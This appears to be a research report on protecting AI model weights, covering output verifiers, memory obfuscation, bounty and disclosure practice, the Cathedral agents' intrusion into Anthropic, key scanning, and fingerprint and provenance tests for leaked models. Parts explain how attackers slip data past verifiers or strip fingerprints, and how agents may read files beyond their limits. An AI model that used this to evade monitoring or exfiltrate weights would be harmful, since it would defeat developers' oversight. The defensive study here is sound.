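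The replacement test combines evidence from many answers. A monitor starts with a score of 1, raises it when an answer contains mismatches that rounding errors rarely cause, and lowers it when an answer looks normal. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. On harmless traffic, the score does not rise on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for calibration errors raises that limit to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration, so a developer might have to recalibrate after an update.

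On all four models in the study, the new test detected every attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It was less reliable against attackers who knew the seed and leaked data slowly, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed them even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. This suggests developers should keep seeds secret. Rinberg and colleagues also advise against letting users choose them.

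Removing a 1 TB model at 0.03 bits per token would take almost three years, assuming 1,000 GB of traffic a day and four bytes of text per token. But a 200-character research secret is only 1,600 bits and would fit in just over 100 answers of 500 tokens each. Checking answers is therefore a reasonable way to protect weights but a poor way to protect small secrets, such as this one or an encryption key.

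*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can double the data that gets past the verifier, which weakens the bound and cuts the slowdown from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

### What the verifier cannot see

The scheme depends on a trusted verifier, because an attacker who controls the verification server could make it approve everything. The scheme also fails if an attacker can change the records, influence the random numbers or predict which answers the verifier will check. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has one more machine to protect. This machine is easier to isolate than an inference server, since it doesn't serve customers and needs to send out little more than its verdicts.

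The scheme also covers only leaks through the text that a model sends to its users. It would not detect an employee copying the weights to a drive, a thief taking a backup, or a signal hidden in the timing of the replies. Rinberg and colleagues present it as one of several defences, along with access controls, protected backups and limits on outbound data.

The verifier also wouldn't stop a model if someone had trained it to reveal its weights. It checks whether an answer matches what an honest run of the model would have produced. The replay would reveal the weights too, so every token would match.

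The 0.5% bound applies only to an attacker who wants to avoid detection. An attacker who doesn't mind setting off the alarm can use all the outbound traffic, and checking an answer after it has left is too late to stop it. A developer could hold each answer until the verifier approves it, but customers would wait longer. The developer could also combine the verifier with an outbound limit. In the 1 TB example, the limit means that even an attacker who ignores the alarm needs a full day, which gives the security team some time to respond and disconnect the server.

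### Hiding weights in memory

Many developers rent GPUs in other companies' data centres, so they don't control who else can get near the hardware. CloakLM is meant for this situation. It assumes that the developer's server software is sound and that the attacker reads raw data from outside it, either from the GPU's memory or from the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

Someone who copies a model's raw data can normally rebuild the model from it, because standard software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM makes this harder by loading the model's layers in random order and scattering the weights around the GPU's memory. It also fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying from it. The server keeps track of where everything is, so the model works as before.

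Jain and colleagues tested this on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they could copy the GPU's memory and rebuild up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they failed to rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. On its own, the meaningless traffic only raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is still too short for most security teams to react.

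CloakLM caused no measurable delay in the model's answers. Shuffling the memory took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and loading took an extra 9.1 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest. The extra loading time is about 1.1 seconds per billion parameters, or per gigabyte at one byte per parameter. A company that loads a model once and runs it for weeks would hardly notice these delays.

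However, CloakLM does not encrypt the weights, so anyone who works out their order can recover them. The researchers tested it against existing attacks, which rely on an orderly layout, and they accept that attackers may adapt. CloakLM also gives no protection against someone who takes over the server, because the server can locate all the weights. A developer that owns its data centre and worries mainly about hacked servers would gain more from a limit on outbound data.

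Encrypting the GPU's memory would be a stronger defence, but Jain and colleagues think it would slow the chip down too much. *Tessera* (2026) projects that on small devices outside data centres, such as the computers in self-driving cars, hardware encryption would still let weights move at 98.4% of the memory's top speed. But that is only about 22 GB per second, and a data-centre GPU can read thousands of gigabytes per second, so the same method may not work there.

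### Building a safe for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all its calculations inside. It would have no operating system and would accept only the few commands needed to run the model. Fixed circuits would keep the weights apart from the memory that handles questions and answers, and the device could erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

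The main attraction of a secure weight module is its simplicity. Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A device with a single job has fewer potential flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it does only what it should. Hardware security modules already protect encryption keys in a similar way, but they do fairly simple calculations, while a secure weight module would need the power of a full GPU.

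Nobody has built a complete module, so its slowdown has not been measured. The proposal's target is less than 10%, compared with the 10–20% that Jain and colleagues give for confidential computing. Leading firms estimate that developing casings that can resist a state would alone take 18 months to four years. The full module is probably several years from production, whereas CloakLM needs only about 300 lines of code and runs on existing GPUs.

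The module would also have to send out answers, and an attacker could try to use them to learn about the weights. Its designers would need to show that no series of questions could reveal too much about the weights. Cryptographers spent decades establishing this for devices that hold keys, and Gekker and colleagues say that no comparable research exists for AI models.

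## How outsiders find and report leaks

In several of the cases above, an outsider noticed the problem before the developer did. Security researchers found the Mythos drafts and the Claude Code source map, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's models in its own systems. Such a discovery helps the developer only if the finder knows whom to tell and isn't afraid to report it.

### What bounties pay for

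An outsider might find a flaw that could cause a leak, such as a storage server that needs no password. They might also find a leak already under way, such as a working password in public code or a copy of the weights on a file-sharing site. Or they might get a model to behave unsafely, for instance by prompting it to explain how to build a weapon. In the 2023 White House pledge, developers promised to encourage reports of unsafe behaviour, but their main bounty programmes mostly pay for security flaws.

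Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for companies. Under its rules of May 2026, Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are outside the programme and go to a separate email address. The rules also exclude physical intrusion, tricking employees and "compromises involving an insider". The insider exclusion is sensible because it discourages people from bribing staff in the hope of a reward. But insiders are a common source of leaks, and someone who learned that an employee was copying files could not count on a reward for reporting it.

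The rules do not mention leaks already under way, but they refer to "any associated indicator of a vulnerability", and a copy of the weights on a file-sharing site surely indicates a security failure. Anthropic would decide whether to pay for such a report.

OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Google opened a bounty for its AI products that October, with a top reward of $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through separate programmes, and in May 2025 offered up to $25,000 for one that worked on a wide range of dangerous questions. A thief could probably sell the weights of a leading model for far more than any of these sums, but most researchers would never deal with such buyers, so a bounty only has to make writing a careful report worth their time.

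Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Four of them belong to the three developers above (Bugcrowd is a competitor of HackerOne):

| Reporting channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Security flaws | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | Security flaws | No | 8–9 | Yes |
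| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Security flaws | No | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No |

None of these is an obvious place to report a leaked copy of a model. Anonymity may also matter more for leaks than for ordinary flaws, because someone who got the weights from a friend, or who works for the vendor that lost them, may come forward only if nobody can identify them.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers did not know how to report problems to OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and people who can't tell which to use sometimes post their findings on social media.

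### From discovery to publication

Security researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before telling the public. For example, a researcher might find that a developer's storage server opens without a password and holds files whose names look like model checkpoints.

The researcher needs to prove that the problem is real while accessing as little as possible. A list of file names and sizes would be enough. Downloading a checkpoint would prove no more, and it would leave a copy of the weights on the researcher's personal computer, where someone else could steal it. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it exists, and not to keep any data they collect.

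The researcher then reports the leak to the company, with steps its staff can repeat. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It also asks researchers to add their HackerOne name to every request they send to its systems, which helps its security team tell tests from attacks, although an attacker could add a name too.

The researcher can publish once the company has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed, so the company can't bury the report by doing nothing. For years the usual deadline was about 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline for flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit remains seven days. Anthropic will also turn to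 an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30.

The deadline is shorter because AI models now find flaws so easily that two people are increasingly likely to find the same one. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone else discovers a flaw, the chance is about 60% over 90 days but only about 26% over 30. But if a fix takes 60 days and the details are published after 30, attackers have a month to use them. Anthropic says it will agree to a longer period where a repair is unavoidably slow, as with critical infrastructure, and will send a proposed fix with its reports where it can.

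Anthropic is less strict with itself. Its bounty rules allow researchers to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The rules refer to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but set no deadline of their own. If 30 days is enough for a volunteer who maintains free software, it should usually be enough for Anthropic, which has far more money.

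### When copies may already be spreading

This routine depends on secrecy to protect people until the company fixes the flaw. With a leak, the secret is already out, and more copies may appear every hour. Three business days is a reasonable time to answer a report about a flaw nobody has used, but far too long to answer one about a working password on a public page.

The right response also depends on what has leaked. Cancelling a leaked password makes every copy useless, but leaked model weights stay usable. Asking websites to remove the weights works best while there are only one or two copies, so anyone who finds them should contact the company's security staff by the fastest route available, and perhaps the website too, without downloading the file or sharing the link.

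Fortune told Anthropic about the leaked Mythos drafts before publishing in March 2026, but when the Claude Code archive leaked that same month, Chaofan Shou posted the link on X. Shou did not cause the leak, and someone else might have posted the file that afternoon. But messaging Anthropic privately first would have given the company a chance to remove the archive while few people knew of it.

Waiting to disclose a leak is harder to justify when the leak is already widely known. Once a model is circulating on a message board, keeping quiet protects nobody, and others may need a warning, such as companies whose private data was used to train the model.

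### Scanning for exposed keys

Many of the leaks that outsiders report involve API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show which account it is using. Often the server checks nothing else, so anyone who has the key can use the account. Programmers should store keys separately from their code, but pasting one into the code is quicker, and the code sometimes ends up on GitHub. Deleting the key from the file later doesn't remove it from the older versions, which GitHub also keeps.

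Automated scanners read new public code as it appears and look for strings in the format of a known key. This is easiest when a company starts all its keys with the same few characters, as xAI does with "xai-". For other keys, a scanner can measure how random a string looks, using a formula called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. A string of 32 identical characters scores 0, and one of 32 different characters scores 5. Ordinary words fall in between because they repeat letters such as "e". A high score can still be a false alarm. For example, Git, which programmers use to track changes to their code, labels each version with 40 characters that look as random as a key.

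A scanner can check whether a key works by making a harmless request, such as listing the models the account can use, and then warn the owner. Criminals also run scanners, so the warning has to arrive quickly and someone has to act on it.

*xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), by the security journalist Brian Krebs, describes how an xAI employee put an API key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and others apparently made for Elon Musk's companies. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the leak through xAI's bounty programme on HackerOne. A few hours later, the code disappeared from GitHub.

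GitGuardian first wrote to the person who had made the mistake, who may never have read the message, so it would be unfair to say that xAI's security team ignored the problem for two months. The team's own reply, which referred GitGuardian to a bounty form, is harder to defend. Those forms are designed for flaws that someone has to reproduce, assess and price, but someone can cancel a working key in a minute and discuss a reward later.

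The leak of access to 52 xAI models that July went much the same way. Krebs identified Marko Elez as the government employee responsible and reported that the key still worked after the code containing it had been taken down. People who have already copied a key can keep using it until it is cancelled, even if the code is gone.

Companies can register the format of their keys with GitHub, which alerts them when one appears in public code. They can then cancel the key automatically instead of depending on an employee to read an emailed warning. They can also limit each key to the models its owner needs. A key leaked by an employee working on one product would then have exposed one or two models instead of 60.

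### Cathedral and Anthropic

Elez later co-founded Cathedral, a security start-up whose AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the case, based on the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral was testing Anthropic under the bounty programme, and its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. Both figures can be right, but the whole effort took longer than 12 hours.

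According to a draft of Cathedral's report, the agents accessed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Anthropic staff's Slack messages about advanced models. Yildirim adds that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights.

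Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it," and the company cut off access the same day, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). A spy would have needed only the part that Anthropic missed. The company has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. It told federal officials and switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

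Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done in Anthropic's systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the "absolute minimum" (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). This doesn't answer the charge about disclosure, since researchers can access very little data and still leave things out of their report. Both companies' logs could probably settle it, but neither company has published them.

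Anthropic's rules also weaken Cathedral's defence, because they bar researchers from deliberately reading the content of communications on the company's systems. A list of Slack channels would have proved that the agents could get in. If Cathedral deliberately read even a few messages, it seems to have gone beyond the minimum.

The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网, Stamos said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration was alarmed that such a young company had got in so fast, and thought foreign competitors might soon do the same.

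Stamos is the better guide, because he described a specific failure and had read the report as a security specialist. The official's comparison with foreign spies is reasonable for trade secrets, which people routinely discuss on Slack. It applies much less to the weights, which Cathedral never reached. Outsiders can't check the technical claims yet, because Cathedral has not named the vendors or the flaws. It had good reason to withhold those details while the vendors were still fixing the flaws.

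### The argument for a safe harbor

A company may sue or ban a researcher if it decides they broke its rules. A safe harbor is a promise not to do so to researchers who follow stated rules in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that every major AI developer should offer one. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

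The terms that users accept when they open an account usually forbid attempts to get harmful answers out of a model, so a researcher who tests its safeguards breaks those terms. The company can then close the account or sue. In the United States it might rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without authorisation, or on a section of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. Researchers who fear this may choose safer topics or share their findings with only a few friends, which leaves the flaws in place.

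Some evidence suggests that the fear is justified. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is imperfect, because the evidence comes mostly from informal conversations among researchers who went ahead with such work. It can't show how many others decided not to start.

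Under the proposal, the company would promise not to sue researchers. It would also promise either not to close their accounts or to reopen them after a fair appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, and each would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved.

Most of this is meant for people who test how models behave. Those who look for leaks were already better off in 2024, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for conventional security research. But these had weaknesses, and Anthropic's terms of 2026 still fall well short of the model text in the proposal:

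| Proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Anthropic's bounty rules, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| No legal action against good-faith researchers | Yes |
| The company is not the only judge of good faith | No |
| Research counts as authorised under computer crime law | Not stated |
| Terms of use that forbid the research do not apply | Not stated |
| The company speaks up for a researcher whom someone else sues | Not stated |
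| Testing for unsafe model behaviour is covered | No |

Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its rules. But it decides who has followed them, and it protects only those who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort. A company just embarrassed by a break-in is a poor judge of the people responsible. Longpre and colleagues call an independent judgment of good faith the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

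The missing promise about lawsuits by other people also matters because Cathedral got in through software belonging to Anthropic's vendors, and a promise from Anthropic can't stop a vendor from suing. No company can grant immunity from criminal charges either. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but a later administration could change that policy.

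Progress since then has been mixed. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne has a standard safe harbor for security research that companies can adopt, and in January 2026 it introduced a second one for research on AI systems. It listed Anthropic's separate, unpaid programme for reporting flaws as covered by the standard safe harbor, but Anthropic closed that programme in May and sent researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty's listing leaves the fields for both safe harbors blank. This may only mean that nobody filled them in, but a researcher reading the listing would have to rely on Anthropic's own wording, which is narrower.

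### Intruders, private data and publicity

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor's protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Anyone who sold data, caused damage or kept a flaw secret would lose it. This argument responds to a common worry that intruders caught inside a company's network could use the safe harbor as an excuse, claiming they were doing research and were about to report it.

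This answer works well against a thief who has already sold something, but less well against one caught on the first day, when even an honest researcher would not yet have reported anything. Companies could reduce the problem by asking researchers to register tests in advance, at least for systems that hold sensitive data. Registration would rule out surprise tests, and some researchers would refuse to give their names, but an unregistered intruder would find it much harder to claim to be a researcher.

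Personal data is a harder problem because the people it belongs to have not agreed to the testing. If Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems, for example, they may come across the salaries of employees who never consented to this. The rules that Longpre and colleagues propose require a researcher who finds such data to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. This limits the harm but doesn't prevent it, because the researcher has already seen the data. Placing fake records in companies' real systems, such as an employee who does not exist, would help. A researcher could then prove a flaw by quoting the fake employee's salary and would have no reason to open a real record.

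AI agents make both problems worse. A human tester who opens a folder of job offers can see what it is and close it, but an agent may read hundreds of files before anyone checks its work. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to set its limits in advance.

Critics also suspect some researchers of wanting publicity. Cathedral had reasons to want it. Yildirim reports that investors valued the company at $1.4 billion, and 凤凰网 reports that three federal agencies had recently hired it for security work. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly taken part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A report that made Anthropic look careless could serve all these interests.

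Publicity is often a researcher's main reward. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for flaws that it arranges for another company to fix, and the ones Cathedral found may well be of this kind. Few people would spend several days finding such a flaw for $100. A safe harbor that excluded anyone who hoped for attention would exclude most security companies, including Wiz, whose report on Microsoft's storage link was both useful and good advertising. It makes more sense to regulate what researchers do. They should wait for the fix, describe accurately what they accessed, and hand over a full record of their actions. Cathedral seems to have waited before naming vendors, but Anthropic disputes that it did the other two.

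### One report for several companies

A safe harbor doesn't help someone who doesn't know where to send a report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system might work. A coordination centre would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, would receive every report about Llama 3.3.

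Longpre and colleagues have since built a version of this, also called FLARE-AI. It first asks a few questions about the kind of problem the reporter has found, then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are required. The reporter can send the report to several developers and databases at once, or download it and deliver it themselves.

The download option is valuable for leaks because a central collection of reports about working keys and exposed servers would be an excellent target for thieves, and each additional recipient could leak the details. A report about a live key should go only to the company that can cancel it. Wider sharing makes sense afterwards, or when the same flaw affects several developers, as it might if they all bought the software through which Cathedral got in.

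The system would be most useful to someone who finds a leak and can't tell whose it is. A key usually reveals which company issued it, and an internal document often has a name at the top. A file of weights may not identify its developer, and whoever posted it may have lied about where it came from. The finder could send a report to every large developer, but each would first have to work out whether the model was its own.

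## Recognising a leaked model

If a model's weights appear online under an invented name, the developer can recognise an exact copy by comparing the file with its own. But people often change a model before passing it on. They may fine-tune it (train it further on new data), merge it (average its weights with another model's) or quantise it (round its weights to make the file smaller). Each of these can change nearly every number in the file. A provenance test looks for traces that survive these changes to decide whether a suspect model derives from a particular source model. How much an examiner can show depends on what they have access to.

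| What the examiner has | Who is usually in this position | What they can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights | The developer, once the suspect's file is public | The weights themselves |
| Only the suspect's weights | Someone who has downloaded the file | The suspect with public models and services |
| Only the suspect's answers | Someone querying a chatbot that may run on a stolen model | Its answers with the source's answers, or with replies the developer planted |

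### How users recognised Miqu

The people who tried to identify Miqu in January 2024 had only its weights to examine. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model on Hugging Face around 28 January, and that someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. Miqu scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on the EQ-Bench test, so people wanted to know who had trained it.

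One clue was that Miqu used Mistral's prompt format, the layout in which a user's message is given to a model. Another was its name, which could stand for "Mistral quantized". Neither is strong evidence, since anyone can copy a format or make up a name.

Users also looked at how Miqu wrote. In a Hugging Face discussion started by the user mrfakename, one person found that it mimicked Mistral's style very closely, and another thought it was most likely a leak of Mistral-Medium, a closed model that people could query. Another user measured Miqu's perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. That user's page, *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, gives a score below 4, close to that of Meta's Llama 2 70B, while the related CodeLlama 70B scored about 5.5. This suggested that Miqu was a fine-tuned Llama 2.

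Some people in mrfakename's discussion wrongly suggested that Miqu was several models merged together, or a "mixture of experts" trained on Mistral-Medium's answers. A mixture of experts uses a component called a router to send each word to a few of its many specialised parts. One user pointed out that the file had no router, which ruled out a mixture of experts. Training on Mistral-Medium's answers was harder to rule out, because a model trained that way might also copy Mistral-Medium's style.

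Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024). He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that he did not ask for the file's removal and only joked that the poster "might consider attribution".

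The users had correctly identified the developer and the original model, but those who thought they had Mistral-Medium itself were probably wrong, since Mensch described an older model. Mistral already offered a similar model for comparison, and Mensch was willing to confirm the leak. People who find other leaked models may not have these advantages.

### Comparing two sets of weights

An examiner with both models' weights can get much stronger evidence. Training starts from random weights, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models started from separate sets of them. If they did, neither model is a modified copy of the other.

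The test relies on the fact that the order of a neural network's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, which do small calculations and pass on the results. If two units within a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Training was also just as likely to produce the reordered copy as the real model.

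Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them where they are, so unit 1 of a copied model still resembles unit 1 of the source. In a model that someone trained separately, unit 1 has no more reason to resemble the source's unit 1 than its unit 900. The examiner can therefore make randomly reordered copies of the source, and count how many are at least as similar to the suspect as the real source is:

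p = (1 + copies at least as similar as the real source) / (1 + all copies)

Suppose the examiner makes 99 copies. If the real source is more similar to the suspect than any of them, p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If the suspect is unrelated, the real source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the copies by similarity, so it would come first one time in a hundred. If 59 copies were at least as similar as the real source, p would be 0.60, which is no evidence of copying. With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01, however similar the source and suspect are. Reaching a p of one in a million would take 999,999 copies.

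Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut. They pair each unit in the source with a similar unit in the suspect, then calculate how closely the pairs follow the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the two units in a pair. The value of r is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and is usually close to 0 for unrelated models. Statisticians know how much r varies by chance, so the examiner can calculate p directly and combine the results from all the layers.

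Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Many of the p-values were too small for the computer to store. The related pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

The researchers also found that Miqu derives from Llama 2 70B, as Mensch had said. Two other models of the same size gave unremarkable p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. But they compared Miqu with Meta's public weights, so the result doesn't confirm the other half of his account, that Mistral retrained them.

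A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after copying the model, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test. In the layers they studied, each unit combines the results of two sets of weights, and a thief has to shuffle both sets the same way to keep the model working. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. For related models they should agree even after shuffling. The second test has no exact guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like ordinary p-values. It also recognised a copy after the researchers replaced any one of 32 layers with a version retrained from scratch.

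Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. If a developer built its secret model on Llama 2, an unknown file could match it because someone else also built on Llama 2. A distilled model counts as unrelated to the model it was distilled from, because it starts from its own random weights. This is the right result for someone looking for leaked weights.

### Planted fingerprints

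If a suspected model runs on someone else's server, the examiner may see only its answers. A developer can prepare for this by planting fingerprints, which are secret prompts that the model answers with fixed replies. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* by fine-tuning the model on prompt-reply pairs before sharing it.

The prompts look like ordinary English because a thief could easily block strings of random characters. Each reply makes sense but is unusual. To choose one, the developer ranks the possible next words by probability, skips the most likely words that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. A completely random word would be more distinctive, but training the model on many of them damages its other abilities.

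An unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving a reply that the developer picked at random from three. If the developer tries M prompts and claims the model when more than m replies match, the chance of a false claim is limited:

chance of a false claim ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

With 10 prompts and a threshold of 6, the chance of a false match could be as high as 24%, which is far too high for an accusation. With 100 prompts and a threshold of 60, it is less than one in a million. Developers also need many fingerprints because they may have to reveal one to prove their claim, and other thieves can then block it.

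Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without much loss of quality. Ordinary fine-tuning left 77% of the fingerprints intact in a model with 1,024 and over 60% in a model with 8,192.

Compressing a model seems to do little harm to its fingerprint. *FPEdit* (2025) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) both report that their fingerprints survived quantisation. Merging the model with another is a greater threat to the fingerprint because it dilutes anything that only one of the models has learned. The *FPEdit* fingerprints became less reliable as the share of the unmarked model rose. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased two older kinds of fingerprint, while its own stayed near 100% after a merge with a mathematics model. These results come mostly from researchers testing their own methods, so the best figures may be optimistic. A checkpoint stolen before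 the developer plants a fingerprint won't have one.

### Comparing ordinary answers

An examiner who has no planted fingerprints to look for can still compare the models' ordinary answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect, the source and several unrelated "control" models the same random prompts and record the next word each produces. Because all language models agree some of the time, the researchers then test whether the suspect agrees with the source significantly more than with any of the controls.

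Suppose the suspect agrees with the source on 450 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 380. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. If the figures were 45 and 38 out of 100, the gap would arise by chance about one time in six. On benchmarks of more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it detected 80–90% of the real relationships. However, two medical models may answer alike because they have similar training, and comparing them with general-purpose controls would make this look like copying.

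*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Its test instead uses the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle the data, and a model predicts documents used late in its training slightly better than those used early. If a suspect model also predicts the later documents better, it is probably connected to that training run. An unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance, so this test also gives an exact p-value.

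The test gave a p-value of at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models it was tried on. Three of the six had become much worse at predicting text, so a thief who escaped detection this way would have damaged the model. The test works best with the suspect model's word probabilities, but the examiner can estimate these from the model's answers.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a suspected copy shares with its source, much as scholars trace a manuscript's ancestry through the variants that copyists passed on. The method selects, from 3,000 multiple-choice questions, 40 on which the source consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the source matched its answers on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10. On randomly chosen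 questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) misspells a few words in each prompt and measures how the answers change. The comparisons in this paper and in Zhang and colleagues' paper both include ZeroPrint, an earlier test based on a similar idea. The table shows the share of related models that each test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

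| Test | Zhang and colleagues' benchmark | Han and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| *Stemma* | 88% | – |
| *SetPrint* | – | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | 19% | 32–37% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | 19% | – |
| REEF, which needs access to the model's internals | – | 63% |

Results also depend heavily on the test conditions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that its test identified over 81% of models after further training or compression, with less than 1.5% false positives. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the same test identified 7%. Zhang and colleagues often prompted the source model in plain text and the suspect model through a chat format, which changes how a model phrases its answers. When they used plain text for both, the best of the older tests identified 82% and Stemma identified 90%. Mixed formats are probably more realistic, because whoever runs a stolen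 model chooses its format.

Zhang et al. and Nikolić et al. both assume that whoever runs the suspect model isn't trying to evade the test. A thief could train the model to answer public test questions differently, so testers should keep some questions private. A model's answers are also poor evidence of how it was copied, because a rival's distilled model may answer like the source without containing any of its weights.

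### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer that shares weights with partners can plant different fingerprints in each copy, which secret prompts reveal. If a copy turns up online, the developer tries all the prompts to see which partner's set works. Such fingerprints might have shown which researcher's copy of LLaMA reached 4chan. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that proving ownership and identifying a recipient are separate abilities. A fingerprint that is the same in every copy can only prove ownership.

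Recipients can defeat simple marks by working together. If three of them run their copies side by side, a prompt planted in only one copy gets an odd answer from that copy, and they can publish the majority answer instead. *BlackCATT* (2026) calls standard marks inherently vulnerable to this kind of attack.

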